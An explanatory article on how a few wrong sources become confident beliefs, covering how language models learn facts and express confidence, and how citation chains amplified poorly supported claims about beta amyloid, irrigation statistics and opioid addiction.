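# How a few wrong sources become a confident belief in a language model

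## Where does a language model get its facts, and what is its confidence?

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and many people now use them to look things up. Most of the answers are right, but some of the wrong ones come from a few web pages or papers that state something false, which the model repeats as settled fact. For example, chatbots presented bixonimania, a disease that does not exist, as real.

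A claim in a language model's answer can come from its training or from search results it is given when it answers. These two routes work so differently that a finding about one often does not apply to the other.

### Facts learned in training

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Developers assemble a corpus, a very large body of text taken mostly from the web, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that did come next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.05 when p is 0.95 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The program adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction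 that would have reduced the penalty. It repeats this process through the whole corpus.

A language model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. Grammar alone can't predict the last word of "The capital of Australia is Canberra", so the model can reduce its penalty for a poor prediction there only by linking Australia, capital and Canberra in its weights. An exposure is one occasion on which the model processes a text that states a claim, and each exposure shifts the weights slightly toward that claim. False sentences shift the weights in the same way as true ones, since nobody labels which are which, and the weights don't record which documents changed them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes this whole stage as density estimation, which means fitting a probability distribution to the text of the corpus.

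Outsiders usually cannot see the corpus of a commercial model, so *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) used nanochat, a family of small models trained on a public corpus of 97 million web documents. For each of thousands of test questions, it counted the documents in the corpus that gave the answer. The number of documents that state a claim is its source frequency. The models then answered the questions with no help. Accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than fifty documents as for answers found in one to five. The smallest models, with 561 million weights, could answer almost nothing, even when the facts were frequent. Frequent facts may also be easier in other ways, so this result does not isolate the effect of one more document. It is consistent with earlier results collected in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*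 (2026), which show that larger models store more facts and that frequent facts take up the space when capacity is limited. Models can also forget facts they have learned. The one-billion-parameter model in *LMEnt* (2025) kept learning and forgetting facts as its pretraining continued.

After pretraining, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant through post-training. They train it on example conversations and by reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Post-training also changes what the model's confidence means.

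### Facts fetched at the moment of answering

A model's other source of facts is retrieval. A chatbot with web access turns the question into search queries, a search engine returns pages, and software places text from those pages in the model's context, which is the text the model processes along with the question. The model still writes its answer token by token, but the likely continuation now depends on the pages as well as the weights. The weights do not change, so the pages leave no trace in the model after the conversation ends.

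One nanochat model with 1.9 billion weights answered about 20 percent of a set of real Google queries from its weights alone, and 47 percent when Gu and colleagues supplied a passage of about 200 words containing the answer. Every one of those passages came from the model's own training corpus, so training on a document is evidently often not enough for a model to use it. The weights still mattered, because even with the right passage in context, the models did better on questions whose answers had also been in the corpus. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in pretraining.

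Retrieval can pick up a new web page at once, but the page can affect the weights only after developers have collected it and trained a model on it. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect pages that may go into training, OAI-SearchBot to collect pages for search, and ChatGPT-User to open a page when a user's question calls for it. If a site owner changes the permissions for search, the system takes about 24 hours to adjust. If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so one bad page can enter through search first and through training later.

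Retrieval and training also differ in how many documents they require. One page is enough for retrieval, because it puts the claim in the model's context. Learning a claim in training generally takes repeated exposure, and how much repetition is a hard question with its own literature.

An error is harder to remove from a model's weights than from search results. A site owner can correct a page, or a search company can drop it, and later searches will no longer return the error. *Beyond Pipelines* (2026) states the standard view that weights reflect the data at training time, and that changing what they store requires retraining or fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of texts. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) invites people to report false statements that ChatGPT makes about them, but promises only to consider a correction in light of "the technical capabilities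 of our models".

A language model may still retain an error that it no longer produces. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained a model on facts one after another until it could no longer answer any question about some of the earlier ones. They then measured the probability the model assigned to a plain statement of each lost fact. For facts taught by repeating the same statement, about 69 percent of the original gain in log-probability remained.

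### Three measures of confidence

A model's confidence is how sure it is of an answer, and researchers measure it in three ways that need not agree.

Token probability comes straight from the model's output. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 after the question, its confidence is 0.9. For longer answers, researchers combine the probabilities of the tokens. A weakness of this measure is that it depends on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the preceding text. The answers scored 0.15 on average after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them.

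Measuring how often repeated answers agree avoids the problem of wording. The researcher asks the same question many times, with some randomness switched on, and groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. If eight out of ten answers are Paris, one is Rome and one is Berlin, the model's confidence in Paris is 80 percent. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use this measure in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*.

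Stated certainty is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "90 percent" or "almost certainly". It is the only one of the three that an ordinary user sees.

No measure of a model's confidence has clearly proved best at predicting whether its answers are right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares agreement, stated certainty and a token-probability measure on 50 difficult science questions put to GPT-4.1 mini, an older model. Their rank correlations with being right were 0.31, 0.21 and 0.19. All three are weak, and with only 50 questions their order could easily be due to chance.

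### Calibration

Confidence is useful only if it matches accuracy, and this match is called calibration. Kalai and colleagues use the classic example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast.

Suppose two models know the same amount, and each answers 72 of 100 questions correctly. Model A gives 90 percent confidence on 40 of the questions and gets 36 of those right, which is 90 percent. It gives 60 percent confidence on the other 60 and gets 36 of those right, which is 60 percent. Model A is calibrated because its confidence matches its accuracy at both levels. Model B gives 95 percent confidence on every question, so it is overconfident by 95 − 72 = 23 points, and its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Calibration is a property of a batch of answers. One wrong answer at 90 percent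 confidence doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated, because a calibrated model should get about one in ten such answers wrong.

Pretraining tends to produce calibration without anyone aiming for it. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why. Suppose a model is right only 60 percent of the time on questions where it is 70 percent confident. Shifting some probability away from its most probable answers on those questions would reduce its penalty, and training should find such an easy improvement. In their tests, models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated by the agreement measure when they answered briefly. Reinforcement learning in post-training broke this calibration, as did letting the model reason at length before answering. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show the same decline after reinforcement learning.

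Users interact with the model after post-training, and its stated confidence is usually high. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, and found that stated confidence averaged 88 percent while 79 percent of answers were correct. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern also found in studies of people. The gap between confidence and accuracy is very large on very hard questions. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometry. The model estimated its chance of resolving each one at 62 percent on average, but it resolved about 10 percent of them.

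Still, overconfidence varies from model to model. In a chart-reading quiz reported in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated about 98 percent confidence, but GPT was right 97 percent of the time and Gemini 84 percent. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models by the squared difference between stated probability and outcome. The best two matched a human volunteer, and the worst was one of the newest. That score depends on knowing the answer as well as judging one's own chances, so it doesn't measure calibration alone, and one volunteer is a weak baseline.

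### What "belief" means here

Saying that a model "believes" a false claim requires a limited definition of belief, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) offers one that can be tested. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three fields, for example patients who might have kidney disease. They asked about each case in 16 ways, such as how probable the disease was, whether the model would order the test, and whether it would take a bet at given odds. Then they checked whether a single hidden number per case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the rest. It did so with good accuracy for highly capable models, but much less well for weaker ones. To that extent, a capable model has a belief about the patient, meaning a stable state that shows up across its answers and choices. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether a model believes anything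 in the sense that a person does.

Their cases are judgments about material in the prompt, so applying the word to a claim learned in pretraining extends its use. The extension is reasonable as long as the word means no more than consistent behavior. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "belief depth" for a measure of how far this consistency goes.

### Copied errors and invented errors

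Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. The model made these dates up rather than repeating them from a wrong document.

Errors of this kind would occur even with a flawless corpus. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so a model that has not learned the date can only guess among 365. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate for such arbitrary facts. Roughly, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the corpus appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained will get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The number of facts seen once serves as an estimate of how many the model has never seen.

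A copied error begins when somebody writes a falsehood that enters the corpus or the search results, and the model then reproduces it. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out" and don't treat it formally, because the mechanism is simple.

The difference matters for confidence. Invented answers tend to vary, as the three birthdays did, so low agreement among repeated answers is a warning. A copied error can come out the same every time, because the model has learned it or is reading it from a page. High agreement then shows that the model has adopted the claim, not that the claim is true. Teaching a model to say "I don't know" more often helps with guessing, but it does little about a claim that the model appears, in the sense above, to know.

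### Ten documents and ten origins

Suppose a toothpaste company issues a press release saying its product halves tooth decay, and ten news sites reprint it. A reader who searches will find ten pages that agree, but all ten have the same origin, the company selling the toothpaste. An independent origin is a source that reached a claim from its own evidence and did not copy it from another source. Ten dental clinics that each ran a trial would be ten independent origins.

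Suppose each source has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. The chance that three clinics working separately are all wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. The chance that all ten reprints of the press release are wrong is still 20 percent, because they are right or wrong together. Real cases often fall in between. For example, one of the ten journalists may have phoned a dentist who seems to be a second source but had already read the press release.

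In pretraining, the penalty depends only on how well the model predicts the next token, so ten reprints of the same text count as ten exposures, or somewhat fewer if the developers removed duplicates from the corpus. In retrieval, the ten pages appear together in the context, and the model has to work out from dates, bylines and shared phrases that they are one source. A capable model can sometimes do that, but readers can't tell whether it has from a token probability, a count of matching answers or a stated confidence of "95 percent".

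## How does a poorly supported claim become accepted in a scientific literature?

Claims are easier to trace in scientific papers than in articles that may have copied a press release, because journals expect authors to cite a source for any claim they did not establish themselves. A patient reader can follow those citations back to see whether they lead to evidence. Researchers have done this for several well-known claims and in some cases found very little evidence.

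Social scientists noticed the problem long before they had software to map it. In 1974 Richard Gelles reported that 55 percent of the families in one sample had experienced violence between spouses. A second researcher cited the figure without its qualifications. Others then cited both papers, and people came to treat a figure from one sample as generally true. Gelles described this in 1980, in a passage reproduced on the language-learning site DiQt. Beverly Houghton had named the pattern the Woozle effect in 1979, after the story in which Winnie-the-Pooh and Piglet walk in circles through the snow and mistake their own footprints for the tracks of more and more animals.

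### Mapping the citations for one claim

Citation network analysis makes this kind of tracing quantitative. Researchers choose one claim and collect every document they can find that states it. Each document is a node in the network. In each one, they find the sentence that contains the claim and note the sources cited for it. Each of those citations is a directed edge, an arrow from the citing document to the cited one. If a paper has eighty references but cites only two of them for the claim, only those two enter the network. The researchers read the cited documents in the same way and continue until they run out of citations.

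A citation path is a chain of citations from one document to another. If A cites B and B cites C, the paths are A to B, B to C, and A to C through B. An end point is a document that cites no source for the claim. Some end points contain data that support the claim, and some state it without data. Others, called dead ends, do not contain the claim, so citing them for it was a mistake.

Suppose paper A is an opinion piece whose author suggests, without data, that a vitamin may slow hearing loss. Five later papers repeat the suggestion without adding any data.

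| Paper | Papers it cites for the claim | Paths leading back to A |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | – |
| B | A | 1 |
| C | A and B | 2 |
| D | B and C | 3 |
| E | C and D | 5 |
| F | D and E | 8 |

The three paths from D are D–B–A, D–C–A and D–C–B–A. Each of the other numbers is the sum of the path counts for the papers cited, with a direct citation of A counting as one.

All eight citation paths from F end at the same opinion piece, which F does not cite and which a reader can reach only after three steps. The claim looks settled to someone who reads F, because F gives two references for it, those lead to more references, and the reader finds no disagreement in any of the six papers. If a team had meanwhile run a trial and found the vitamin useless, nothing in the table would change unless somebody cited the trial.

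The number of paths also grows much faster than the number of papers. These six papers and nine citations produce 40 paths, including those that stop short of A. A seventh paper citing E and F would add two citations and 32 paths. The path count therefore measures repetition and can rise steeply without any new research.

Some copying is not visible in real citation networks. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* deals with authors who take a claim from an intermediate paper but cite only the original. If F's author had read D and cited only A, the map would show F as another paper that drew directly on A.

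### Beta amyloid in muscle

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) maps the citations behind a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim is that patients' muscle fibers produce beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibers. Greenberg found 242 papers that addressed this claim, linked by 675 citations, with 220,553 chains of citations supporting it. At least 200 journal articles had presented the claim as likely or as established fact, and it was influencing treatment trials.

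Far fewer papers contained relevant data. Greenberg compared four that supported the claim with six that weakened or contradicted it. All four supporting papers came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data, so they were far from independent. They also didn't report how many muscle fibers were affected. On the other side, three independent laboratories had examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibers in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although samples of this type typically contain thousands of fibers.

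Of 214 later citations to these ten papers, 94 percent went to the four that supported the claim and 6 percent to the six that weakened it. This preference for citing supportive papers is called citation bias. Two of the six neglected papers came from the same group as the four popular ones, so the bias was not simply a preference for one laboratory over its rivals. In one of those two, the group reported that immune cells invading the muscle also made beta amyloid, and that this happened in other inflammatory muscle diseases too. The group never cited those data again, although it cited other papers with data 104 times when writing about beta amyloid.

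Greenberg tested how much the citation bias mattered by simulating a network in which everyone who supported the claim also cited the contrary evidence available at the time. An algorithm like those search engines use to rank web pages then placed five of the six neglected papers among the authorities. The original ranking therefore depended on selective citation, though the simulation cannot show what neurologists would have believed if they had read the neglected papers.

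Citation bias explains why the contrary data were overlooked, but not how four papers grew into a literature of hundreds. Much of that growth was amplification, an increase in the number of papers that assert or support a claim without adding data on it. Most of the amplification came through review articles. One review lay on 63 percent of the paths in the network, and four reviews from the same research group lay on 95 percent, compared with about 2 percent for a randomly chosen paper. Between 1996 and 2007, supporting citations grew sevenfold and supporting paths 777-fold. The contrary view reached only 21 citations and 28 paths, although nobody published a rebuttal of the contrary data.

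Laboratory models of the disease indirectly amplified the claim. Researchers made animals and cell cultures produce too much of the protein, and justified these as models of the human disease by citing the four supporting papers. Of their 32 citations to the data, 31 were to those four papers. Other authors then cited the models in support of the original claim, although engineering a mouse to overproduce a protein provides no evidence that patients overproduce it.

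Greenberg's third category is invention, the creation of apparent facts through citation. One form, diversion, changes the meaning of a source. A team found no beta amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients, and found the precursor or beta amyloid in only a "few fibres" in the other two. Three later papers cited this result as confirming the claim. Over the next ten years, those three citations led to 7,848 citation paths supporting the claim.

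Another form, transmutation, turns a hedged statement into a fact by citation alone. In one of the four supporting papers, certain beta amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it and stated as fact, without any new experiment, that the deposits come before the holes that form in diseased fibers. The order matters because damage that comes first is a better candidate for the cause of the disease. In all, 27 papers presented the early appearance of beta amyloid as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact, with 37 citations in support. Nine of those citations were dead ends, leading to papers with nothing about the order of events.

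Some authors also listed short conference abstracts as if they were full papers. Greenberg counted 17 such citations in seven papers. A reader would have assumed that reviewers had examined the methods and data behind the abstracts, but nobody had published those methods or data.

The claim also helped to win research money. Greenberg asked the US National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American medical research, for 27 successful grant proposals and received nine. Eight of them contained citation bias or invention. In one, the applicants wrote that the build-up of the precursor protein was "an early event", and that this justified concentrating on beta amyloid. They cited two papers, but one presented the idea only as a hypothesis, and the other called it likely, citing the first. The agency chose the nine proposals, so they are not a random sample, but they show how a claim can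 attract funding for more research that takes it for granted.

None of this requires much dishonesty. No review article mentioned the contrary data, so many authors may not have known about them. Greenberg also points out that researchers have little more to write about after a negative result, while a positive result leads to follow-up papers that cite it. Authors who accept the prevailing view find it easier to publish and get funding. Readers of a single paper treat a new claim as false until the data convince them, but once a claim is familiar across a literature, people accept it until somebody disproves it.

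Greenberg ran no experiments to test whether the claim is true, so the study shows only that confidence in it had exceeded the evidence. Classifying the citations also took judgment, and a second neurologist checked the extracted text and citations for 17 percent of the papers, including all those with primary data. Later accounts distorted the study itself, a small example of the process it describes. Ten days after it was published, The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), a blog about academic publishing, described it as a study of muscle in Alzheimer's patients. *Distortions in Scientific Literature* (Dong, Huang and Zhou, 2018), which replicated the analysis, also described it as being about Alzheimer's research.

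### Is this case typical?

Greenberg picked a single claim, which cannot show how common such distortions are, but some other literatures look similar. In *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, Leng (2018) applied a version of the method to whether people with heart disease benefit from changing the fat in their diet. By 1984 there were four relevant randomized trials. One trial's author thought the results favored the diet, and the other three trials' authors did not. Of 28 reviews that supported the diet, 23 cited only the favorable trial.

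The evidence that supportive articles are cited more was weaker in the literature on whether chlorinated swimming pools contribute to childhood asthma. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017) examined 36 articles, which contained 191 of the 570 possible citations to one another. Articles that supported a link had 1.8 times the odds of being cited, but the result was not robust. Sharing an author with the citing article raised the odds about fivefold. Researchers in this field also cited articles with data far more often than reviews and commentaries, which is the opposite of what amplification would produce.

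Duyx and colleagues summarize an analysis across many fields, which found that positive studies received 32 percent more citations than negative ones on average, with large differences between fields. Selective citation is thus a general problem, but a split of 94 to 6 is probably near the extreme. Research on citation bias can also omit relevant papers. Gøtzsche reports in *Citation bias* that a systematic review of 52 studies on the subject, also by Duyx's group, missed a relevant paper he had published in 1987.

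### How much food and water does irrigation account for?

Two claims about irrigation are repeated much more widely than the beta amyloid claim, which belonged to a small medical specialty. One is that irrigation produces 40 percent of the world's crops, and the other is that it takes 70 percent of the fresh water people withdraw. Researchers often cite these figures at the start of a paper to show that their subject matters. The World Bank uses the 70 percent figure to argue for moving water from farms to cities and industry.

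Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, collected 3,693 documents from 1966 to 2024 that made one of these claims or were cited for one. About 30 percent of the documents in each citation network were end points, where a chain of citations stopped. Having so many end points makes a claim look as if it had been confirmed many times separately, but almost none of them contained supporting data.

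The estimate of how many documents provide original data depends on how one percentage is read. In the summary of their paper, Puy and colleagues write that about 1.5 percent of "the documents cited" provide original data. In the results, they write that 30 percent of the documents are end points, and that 1.5 percent of this 30 percent provide supporting data. The second version is more specific, and it gives roughly 17 documents. A University of Birmingham press release, *Widely cited stat on global water and food security ‘hearsay’*, says instead that 1.5 percent of the documents "citing these statistics" contain original data. Applied to the whole collection, that would mean about 55 documents, three times too many.

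Most of the citation paths did not lead to supporting data. For the food claim, about 40 percent of the paths ended in documents that did not contain the number, and another 40 percent in documents that gave it without data or a source. For the water claim, each share was about 30 percent. Adding the two shares for each claim gives the headline figure of 60 to 80 percent. That figure is rough because the formula in the methods section counts documents with a path to such an end point rather than the paths themselves. At least six documents cite a 2014 United Nations report for the 40 percent figure, but the report does not contain it.

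The oldest original source that Puy and colleagues found for the food claim is a 1974 book in Russian by the Soviet hydrologist L'vovich. L'vovich forecast that irrigation would have to supply 40 percent of the world's *grain* in 2000, but did not measure the share of the world's food that comes from irrigation. Only one document in the network cites the book, so it probably did little to spread the number.

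Authors today are more likely to cite Aquastat, a database run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Since 1995, its grain data have covered only 47 countries, none of them in Europe or the Americas. A citation of Aquastat looks like a citation of a measurement, but nearly all of these values are imputed, and the database has carried them forward since 1995 without an update.

Transmutation occurred on 9 percent of the paths. Some changes were small, such as "approximately 70%" becoming "70%". Others were larger, such as "40–45%" becoming 40 percent. On about 8 percent of the paths, authors instead added a hedge that their source did not have. Careless citation in this literature therefore both removed and added uncertainty, but the larger problem was the lack of data at the end of the paths.

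A poorly supported number can still be right. Puy and colleagues recalculated both figures from the available datasets and models, varying the uncertain inputs over their plausible ranges. They estimated that irrigation accounts for between 18 and 50 percent of wheat and maize production and between 45 and 90 percent of water withdrawals. The popular figures, 40 percent of production and 70 percent of withdrawals, lie inside those ranges. Forty percent looks somewhat high, since 80 percent of the simulations fell below it. Seventy percent is a reasonable estimate despite its poor citations. If anything, it looks low, because the middle 95 percent of the simulations ran from 70 to 85 percent. The citations did not justify the precision of the two numbers or the impression that many people had checked them.

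### A letter about opioid addiction

In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick. They had looked through the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, and concluded that addiction was rare in such patients.

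Unlike the opinion piece in the made-up network, this letter reported data, but the data covered little. Porter and Jick did not report the doses, how long treatment lasted or how long the patients were followed. Data on patients who take painkillers for a few days in hospital are weak evidence about patients who take them at home for years for back pain.

Leung and colleagues, a team in Toronto, examined how later authors had used the letter and published the results in the same journal in 2017. They found 608 citations up to March of that year. Inverse reported that 439 of them (72.2 percent) used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids. According to The Washington Times (2017), 491 (80.8 percent) left out that the patients were in hospital. This omission is the more serious problem, because it makes the finding appear to apply to everyone. A paper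 that said addiction was rare among hospital patients with no history of it would have reported the letter correctly.

Some authors went much further. A 1998 paper, quoted in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, claimed that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". In 2001 *TIME* magazine called the letter a "landmark study", according to an article from Rutgers University. This is the Woozle effect again, with a finding losing its qualifications as writers repeat it.

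Leung and colleagues wrote that they believed the citations helped cause the opioid crisis in North America, because the letter eased doctors' fears about addiction. David Juurlink, who led the analysis, told CBS News that the letter was "the key bit of literature" that helped manufacturers convince doctors. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, thought it unlikely that the letter alone had a profound effect on care.

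Citation counts cannot show whether the letter contributed to the opioid crisis, because they do not measure whether its claim reached doctors and changed what they prescribed. Citations of the letter more than doubled in 1996, the year Purdue Pharma began selling the opioid OxyContin. That timing is consistent with the claim influencing prescribing, but also with the promotion of opioids creating a demand for papers that called them safe.

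There is better evidence that the claim reached doctors. In *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024) searched company documents that lawsuits had made public. They found a template letter that Purdue gave its sales staff for answering doctors who worried about addiction. It cited Porter and Jick and misstated how long the patients had taken opioids. Porter and Jick's own letter was one of 15 articles that the industry used to support its claims. Five of the 15 were used to claim that opioids rarely cause addiction, so the sales staff would have had other papers to cite without Porter and Jick.

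The best evidence on prescribing and deaths concerns marketing rather than citations. When OxyContin was launched, five US states required doctors to use special triplicate forms for opioid prescriptions. *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis* reports that Purdue's own surveys suggested this requirement discouraged doctors from prescribing strong opioids. Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, found that overdose deaths had been higher in those five states than elsewhere before the launch but grew much more slowly afterward. *Opioid Prescriptions Can Lead to Misuse and Poor Job Performance*, an article from the health policy institute Penn LDI, reports that the other states would have had 34 percent fewer overdose deaths a year from 1996 to 2017 if their initial exposure to OxyContin had been as low.

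Doctors in all the states could read the same journals, so the letter and its citations cannot explain that gap on their own. The letter and its citations may well have made the marketing more persuasive where it was heaviest. Juurlink's description of the letter as the key piece of literature is stronger than this evidence supports, and nobody has estimated how many prescriptions resulted from the letter.

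## How often are sources misquoted, and how far does one error spread by copying?

The cases of beta amyloid, irrigation and the opioid letter don't show how often authors misreport their sources in general. To measure this, researchers sample references from ordinary journal articles, look up each source and check whether it supports the sentence that cites it. If it doesn't, they count a quotation error. These errors can occur in paraphrases as well as in words in quotation marks, but misspelled names and wrong page numbers don't count.

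Most of these studies divide the errors into major and minor ones. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, gives examples of both. In a major error, one paper cited an article as evidence that alcohol raises the risk of esophageal cancer, but the article was about treatment and did not discuss causes. In a minor error, another paper stated that vitamin A levels in the blood had no association with later cancer, citing a study that had looked only at breast cancer. This counts as minor, although papers citing the opioid letter left out its hospital setting in much the same way.

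### One quotation in six

Baethge and Jergas (2025) give the largest summary of this work in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*. They pooled 46 studies, published between 1984 and 2022, that covered 32,074 quotations. They estimate that 16.9 percent of quotations in medicine are wrong and that 8.0 percent contain major errors. The 16.9 percent includes some secondary quotations, where an author cites a review for a result from another paper, and the statement itself may be correct.

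The error rate has not improved in about forty years, even though sources have become far easier to look up. Prestigious journals have only a slightly lower error rate than others. In an earlier study by Baethge, 21 percent of the wrong quotations were rated as highly important to the citing paper's message, and only 5 percent as negligible.

The average of 17 percent is a fair summary of the medical literature, but error rates vary so much between studies that it is a poor guide to any particular journal. Baethge and Jergas report an I² of 98 percent, so sampling chance explains almost none of the variation. Their 95 percent prediction interval, the range in which the error rate found by a similar new study would probably fall, runs from 5 to 46 percent. Some of the variation reflects real differences between journals and fields, and some comes from the people doing the checking. In one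 study, two raters agreed poorly about which quotations contained minor errors.

Ten years earlier, the same two researchers had estimated a much higher error rate, 25.4 percent, from 28 studies in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015). The fall to 16.9 percent comes almost entirely from a change in the denominator rather than more accurate quoting. Most of the older studies divided the number of errors by the number of references checked, but an article often cites the same reference in several places and can misquote it in each. If a team checks 100 references that are quoted 156 times in all and finds 25 errors, the rate is 25 errors per 100 references, but only 16 percent of the quotations are wrong.

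Baethge and Jergas found an average of 1.56 quotations per reference in the studies that reported this ratio, and used it to estimate the number of quotations in 22 studies that did not report it. When they recalculated their 2015 analysis in the same way, the error rate fell to 17.0 percent. Mogull had already made a similar correction and got 14.5 percent from 15 studies, leaving out secondary quotations where the data allowed.

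This correction may go too far. Studies that needed no estimated denominator had an average error rate of 21.5 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for studies that needed one. This gap supports Baethge and Jergas's view that their overall figure is more likely too low than too high.

Psychology has a similar error rate. *The problem of miscitation in psychological science* (Cobb, Crumly and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,347 citing claims in 89 articles from eight leading journals with the original findings. It rated 81.2 percent of the claims as accurate, 9.3 percent as leaving out important nuances, and 9.5 percent as completely mischaracterizing the finding.

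### Scoring 13 million citations

Checking citations by hand is slow, so Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, automated a version of it. They started with about 42 million papers in English and kept only simple cases, sentences that give background from earlier work and cite a single source at the end. One program picked out the sentences in the cited paper that stated results or conclusions. Another scored how well each of these matched the citing sentence, from 1 for completely different claims to 5 for identical ones. The highest score became the citation's fidelity score. This produced 13 million sentence pairs, most with scores around 3.5.

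Fidelity was higher when authors cited their own work, recent papers, papers in their own field and papers anyone could read for free. It was lower when the first author was more senior. Cobb and colleagues found no relationship with seniority in their smaller sample, but they counted errors rather than scoring similarity.

Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of citing through an intermediate paper. Suppose paper B cites an original paper A. Paper C cites both A and B, while paper D cites only A, for the same claim. Across about 50,000 such pairs of C and D from the same year and field, C's account of A scored an average of 0.06 lower than D's. C's score also tended to be lower when B had reported A poorly. Chen and colleagues call this the telephone effect, after the game in which a whispered message changes as it passes from person to person.

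A difference of 0.06 on a scale from 1 to 5 is tiny, and it may not come from reading B. Papers that cite more of the surrounding literature may give less space to the details of A. The link between B's score and C's may also exist because both papers describe a claim that is hard to put in one sentence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can mean either a misrepresentation or a loose paraphrase, so the scores are not error rates.

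Language models could judge citations more directly, but they can be too lenient. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) describes a citing sentence that said a new dataset had 300 more annotations than the previous one. A language model calculated the real difference as 278 but still accepted 300 as "a reasonable approximation". One such error is harmless, but a checker that accepts small changes will also miss a claim gradually losing its qualifications as it passes from paper to paper.

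### A model of copying

Repeated misprints are better evidence of copying than repeated claims, because two authors are unlikely to make the same typing error by chance. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints to estimate how many authors consult the papers they cite. Their main example was a 1973 physics paper that had about 4,300 citations by late 2002. Of these, 196 contained a misprint in the volume, page or year. These included only 45 distinct misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

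In their copying model, each new author finds the paper in the reference list of a randomly chosen earlier paper. With probability R, the author takes the citation details from the original, and otherwise copies them from the list. Either way, the author makes a new misprint with probability M.

Let x be the share of existing citations that are wrong. The next citation will be wrong if its author makes a new misprint, which has probability M. It will also be wrong if the author makes no new misprint but copies a citation that is already wrong, which has probability (1 − M)(1 − R)x. The share settles when the next citation is exactly as likely to be wrong as the existing ones:

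x = M + (1 − M)(1 − R)x

Collecting the terms with x gives x(R + M − MR) = M, and therefore

x = M / (R + M − MR)

The share of citations that are wrong depends on M, the rate at which people make new misprints, and R, the fraction of authors who consult the original. If everyone consults the original, the share is M. If nobody does, it rises toward 100 percent, however rare new misprints are. When M is much smaller than R, the share is roughly M/R, so if one author in five consults the original, it is almost five times M.

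For the physics paper, M is about 45/4,300, or 1 percent, because someone must have introduced each of the 45 distinct misprints. The share of wrong citations is 196/4,300, or 4.6 percent. Putting these two numbers into the formula gives an R of about 0.22. Authors introduce new misprints in about 1 percent of citations, and copying raises the share of wrong citations to 4.6 percent. Simkin and Roychowdhury calculated R from the 4.6 percent, so the formula's agreement with that figure isn't a successful prediction.

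*Theory of citing* (2011) gives a quicker way to derive R. Of the 196 misprints, 151 were repeats, so each of the 45 new ones was copied about 3.4 times on average. Someone copying a reference doesn't know whether it is right, so correct references should get copied about as often. That means about 3.4 copies for every reference taken from the original, so about one citation in 4.4, or 23 percent, is taken from the original.

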